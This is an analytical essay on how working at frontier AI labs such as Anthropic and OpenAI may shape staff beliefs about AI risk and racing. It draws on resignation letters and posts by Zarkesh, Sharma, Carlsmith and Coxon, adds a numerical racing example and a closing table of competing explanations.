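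Zarkesh writes that the same incentive affects individuals. For people whose identity is rooted in altruism, the thought that their work may be harmful is "extraordinarily uncomfortable". Zarkesh found that thought harder to dismiss as competitors came to share more of Anthropic's concerns about AI. The biases were hard to see because Zarkesh's colleagues were clever, well-meaning and biased in the same way. Zarkesh questioned the company's effect on the world while working there, but did not fully recognize "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until after leaving.

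Whether someone wants their lab to race can depend heavily on their opinion of its rivals. Suppose Ruth thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if her lab builds the most powerful AI first, and 20 percent if a rival does. The rival is certain to win if her lab stays out. Racing would give her lab an even chance of winning, but the extra competition would add 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The chance of catastrophe is then 20 percent if her lab stays out and 18 percent if it races (the average of 10 and 20, plus 3), so she should want it to race.

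Suppose she decides the rival is more careful than she thought, and lowers its figure from 20 to 14 percent. The chance is now 14 percent if her lab stays out and 15 percent if it races. Ruth is less afraid than before, because 15 is lower than 18, but she now has to conclude that her work makes things worse.

This is close to what dissonance theory predicts. The belief "I am someone who helps the world" conflicts with the belief "my work may be harming it", and a third belief, "the others would do it worse", removes the conflict by justifying the work.

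Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, gives a similar account. He thinks Anthropic tends to accumulate power as long as this doesn't make it look bad, or at least doesn't make it look worse than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In his view, staff want to look good to themselves and each other, not only to outsiders. His account is weaker evidence, since he worked there years earlier and says he is imagining parts of the company's history. He also published his essay a month before Zarkesh's letter, so the two may not be independent.

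Belief in Anthropic's superiority was much of the reason for joining, and Zarkesh does not say that Anthropic created that belief. If the letter is right, the job mainly kept the belief in place while evidence against it accumulated, which would still be an effect of the job. If Ruth would have come to trust the rivals more at her nonprofit but did not at the lab, then the lab has affected what she believes, even though comparing her opinions on her first and last days would show no difference.

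### Leaving is a decision too

Leaving a lab may also change what people believe, which complicates Zarkesh's account and every other former employee's. Quitting a well-paid job with admired colleagues is a hard choice, and after making it Zarkesh became more convinced of some of the reservations that had led to it, as post-decision dissonance would predict. The doubts came before the decision, so it cannot have created them, but it may have strengthened them.

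Zarkesh also talked to different people after resigning. The next three months included hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. Employees of other labs presumably think better of those labs than Anthropic's staff do. If people drift towards the views of those they talk to, we would expect Zarkesh to think better of Anthropic's rivals after these conversations, even if Anthropic had been right about them.

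Coming to believe that you used to reason badly is not strong evidence that you did, because old arguments look like excuses once you have changed your mind. A researcher who joins a lab and becomes less worried about AI might say that she never noticed how much her friends at the nonprofit had frightened one another. Someone who became more worried might describe the same experience just as sincerely, and at least one of them could be wrong.

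The letter has features that self-justification would not obviously produce. Zarkesh gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for bringing in outside evaluators, delaying the training of its next model and moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Someone who needed to criticise an employer they had rejected would have little reason to include this praise. Zarkesh also acknowledges that OpenAI may favour a particular way of pacing AI development because it would suit OpenAI commercially, which is a more careful judgement than a simple switch of loyalties would produce.

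The people who speak publicly are also a poor guide to how common their experience is. Suppose 500 of a lab's 5,000 employees have lost faith in it. If 1 in 50 of them writes about why, and 1 in 500 of the other 4,500 writes in the lab's defence, readers will see ten critical accounts and nine favourable ones. They might think the staff are evenly split when nine in ten still support the company. Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic. That could mean that few people share these doubts, or that few people with doubts are willing to leave.

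### Acting against unchanged values

Some people leave without reporting a change of mind. *Why I Left Anthropic* contains the letter Mrinank Sharma sent to colleagues before his last day, 9 February 2026. In two years at Anthropic, he studied why AI models flatter their users and helped build defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He praises his colleagues' kindness, intelligence and willingness to make difficult decisions, and says he achieved what he wanted to.

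Sharma's complaint is about how people act. He had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He does not say that anyone stopped holding those values or came to think AI was safe. People can give in to deadlines every week and still know they would rather not.

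This is a different danger from the one critics usually describe. Sharma seems to have stayed uncomfortable and then changed his situation, rather than changing a belief to ease the discomfort. His colleagues might have changed their beliefs, found a justification or put up with the discomfort, but we can't tell which from the letter.

It is also hard to know how much the pressures had to do with his leaving. Sharma writes that the world is in peril from a series of crises, and that he hopes to study poetry. He described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, but confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. His letter is good evidence that a safety researcher at Anthropic could keep his values for two years, but it gives very little evidence of how often the company acted against its own values.

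### Reasons for joining and staying

*Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the fullest account by someone about to join a lab. Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risks of AI.

Carlsmith wanted to help write the document describing the character and values of Claude, Anthropic's model. He thought this was a philosophical problem that suited his skills, and he expected to learn how labs really work after years of writing about them from a distance. He also argued that a lab can do some things better than outsiders can, such as researching the most capable models or warning credibly that they are dangerous. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

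He took the objections seriously. He was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost, and wished he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if it should. He thought the only good justification for building superintelligence now was that somebody else might do so anyway. He held this view before he started at Anthropic, so working there cannot have caused it, although he may have picked it up from friends who already worked there.

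Carlsmith also planned for the possibility that the job would distort his views. He negotiated the right to write publicly about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there. He intended to stay in touch with people who disagreed with him and to try to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave. But he chose to accept equity, both for his own freedom and family and to have money to give away, and acknowledged that it created a conflict of interest.

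In a comment beneath the post, an Anthropic employee argued that equity was a very small part of the problem and that other sources of bias, many of them social, seemed much stronger. These included friends and colleagues, a secure and prestigious job, a wish not to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of knowing things that outsiders don't. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that this was a risk and that readers were entitled to doubt the answer.

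Others have stayed at labs, or taken a position connected with one, while warning about the dangers of AI. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Julie Steele, who works on OpenAI's safety team, called for the industry to slow down. The researcher Paul Christiano warned that rapid progress could very soon lead to an irreversible loss of control, and that most people could die. OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation. Someone who thinks a company is dangerous may reasonably want a vote on how it is run.

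Researchers said similar things off the record. Qureshi summarizes a conversation with an interviewer who asked frontier lab researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all had no idea, and they admitted that mass job losses were coming, but they kept building. A smaller group was indifferent to a future run by AIs instead of people, or even preferred it. Dissonance theory doesn't apply to that group, because their work does not conflict with what they want.

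### What insiders know

Staff know a great deal that outsiders cannot check, but mostly about their own lab. They see models before release, and Zarkesh says that the labs' most closely guarded information includes figures on how well the underlying models predict text and how fast they are improving. If the people who see this information are more worried than other researchers, outsiders have good reason to worry more, even after allowing for labs' tendency to attract believers.

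Staff can also observe how their managers behave. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although he feared the race would eventually make it do so. He had just resigned in protest and would presumably have mentioned an example if he had one, so his remark is more useful than the same remark from a spokesperson. But he had been there for only four months, and large labs keep many projects secret from their own staff.

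Ruth is in a much worse position to judge a rival lab. At Anthropic she would see no more of OpenAI's unreleased models than a university professor does. Much of what she heard about OpenAI's leaders might come from colleagues who had left because they distrusted those leaders. These colleagues worked there and may be right, but they no longer see the company from the inside.

This matters because the case for racing depends heavily on what rivals are like. Staff know most about how capable their own models are, and much less about whether someone else would handle such models worse. Zarkesh could therefore have learned from talking to people at other labs after leaving, even if they were biased in favour of their employers, because they knew something that Anthropic's staff did not.

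### Checking the predictions

The table compares this testimony with the explanations given at the beginning. Where the testimony supports a prediction, it usually comes from a few people.

| Explanation | Favoured | Contradicted | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Discomfort that staff ease by distrusting rivals | Complete denial of the danger | Whether beliefs shifted around the decision to join |
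| Socialization | Shared biases that are hard to see from inside | A general drift towards thinking AI is safe | Whether colleagues became alike or arrived alike |
| Escalation | Reluctance to make any decision that risks falling behind | Nothing clearly | What leaders without a past to defend would do |
| Groupthink | Little beyond what socialization also explains | A staff that never disagrees in public | What people hold back in meetings |
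| Selection | Beliefs that Zarkesh and Carlsmith held before joining | Selection as the whole story, if Zarkesh's account is right | How much of the gap between staff and outsiders it explains |
| Financial interest | Greater trust in companies among industry experts | The idea that the largest shareholders would be the least worried | Whether views change when people sell |
| Learning | Confidence in rapid progress, which events have supported | Nothing clearly | How much of any change came from inside information |
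| Silence | Executives who sound calmer in public than in private | The idea that nobody still employed can speak openly about extinction | What the silent majority thinks |

Zarkesh's change of mind after leaving is the closest thing here to a test of timing. Silence does not explain it well, because Zarkesh reports a new belief, not just new freedom to say it. Money would also be a poor explanation if Zarkesh still owned shares in Anthropic, as most of its staff did when the letter appeared. Dissonance, new information and the influence of new people all fit, but all three changed at once. A better test would be to find people who left reluctantly, for example because a spouse had to move abroad, and see whether their opinion of rival labs also rose.

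Coxon's case is harder to explain if labs reliably convert their staff. He spent most of three years at OpenAI and then criticised its staff for not taking the stakes seriously enough. But nobody has published what he believed when he started. He may have become more worried while he was there, or he may have ended up less worried than if he had never worked there.

Carlsmith's post at least supplies the missing starting point for one person. Besides giving his double-digit estimate of the risk, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thought the median person at Anthropic was, and that the company might one day have to drop out of the race alone. If he now repeated the estimate but had quietly given up the idea of dropping out, a reader could ask him what he had learned that changed his mind. It would be more reassuring if he cited evidence about the rivals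 than if he cited how thoughtful his colleagues were.
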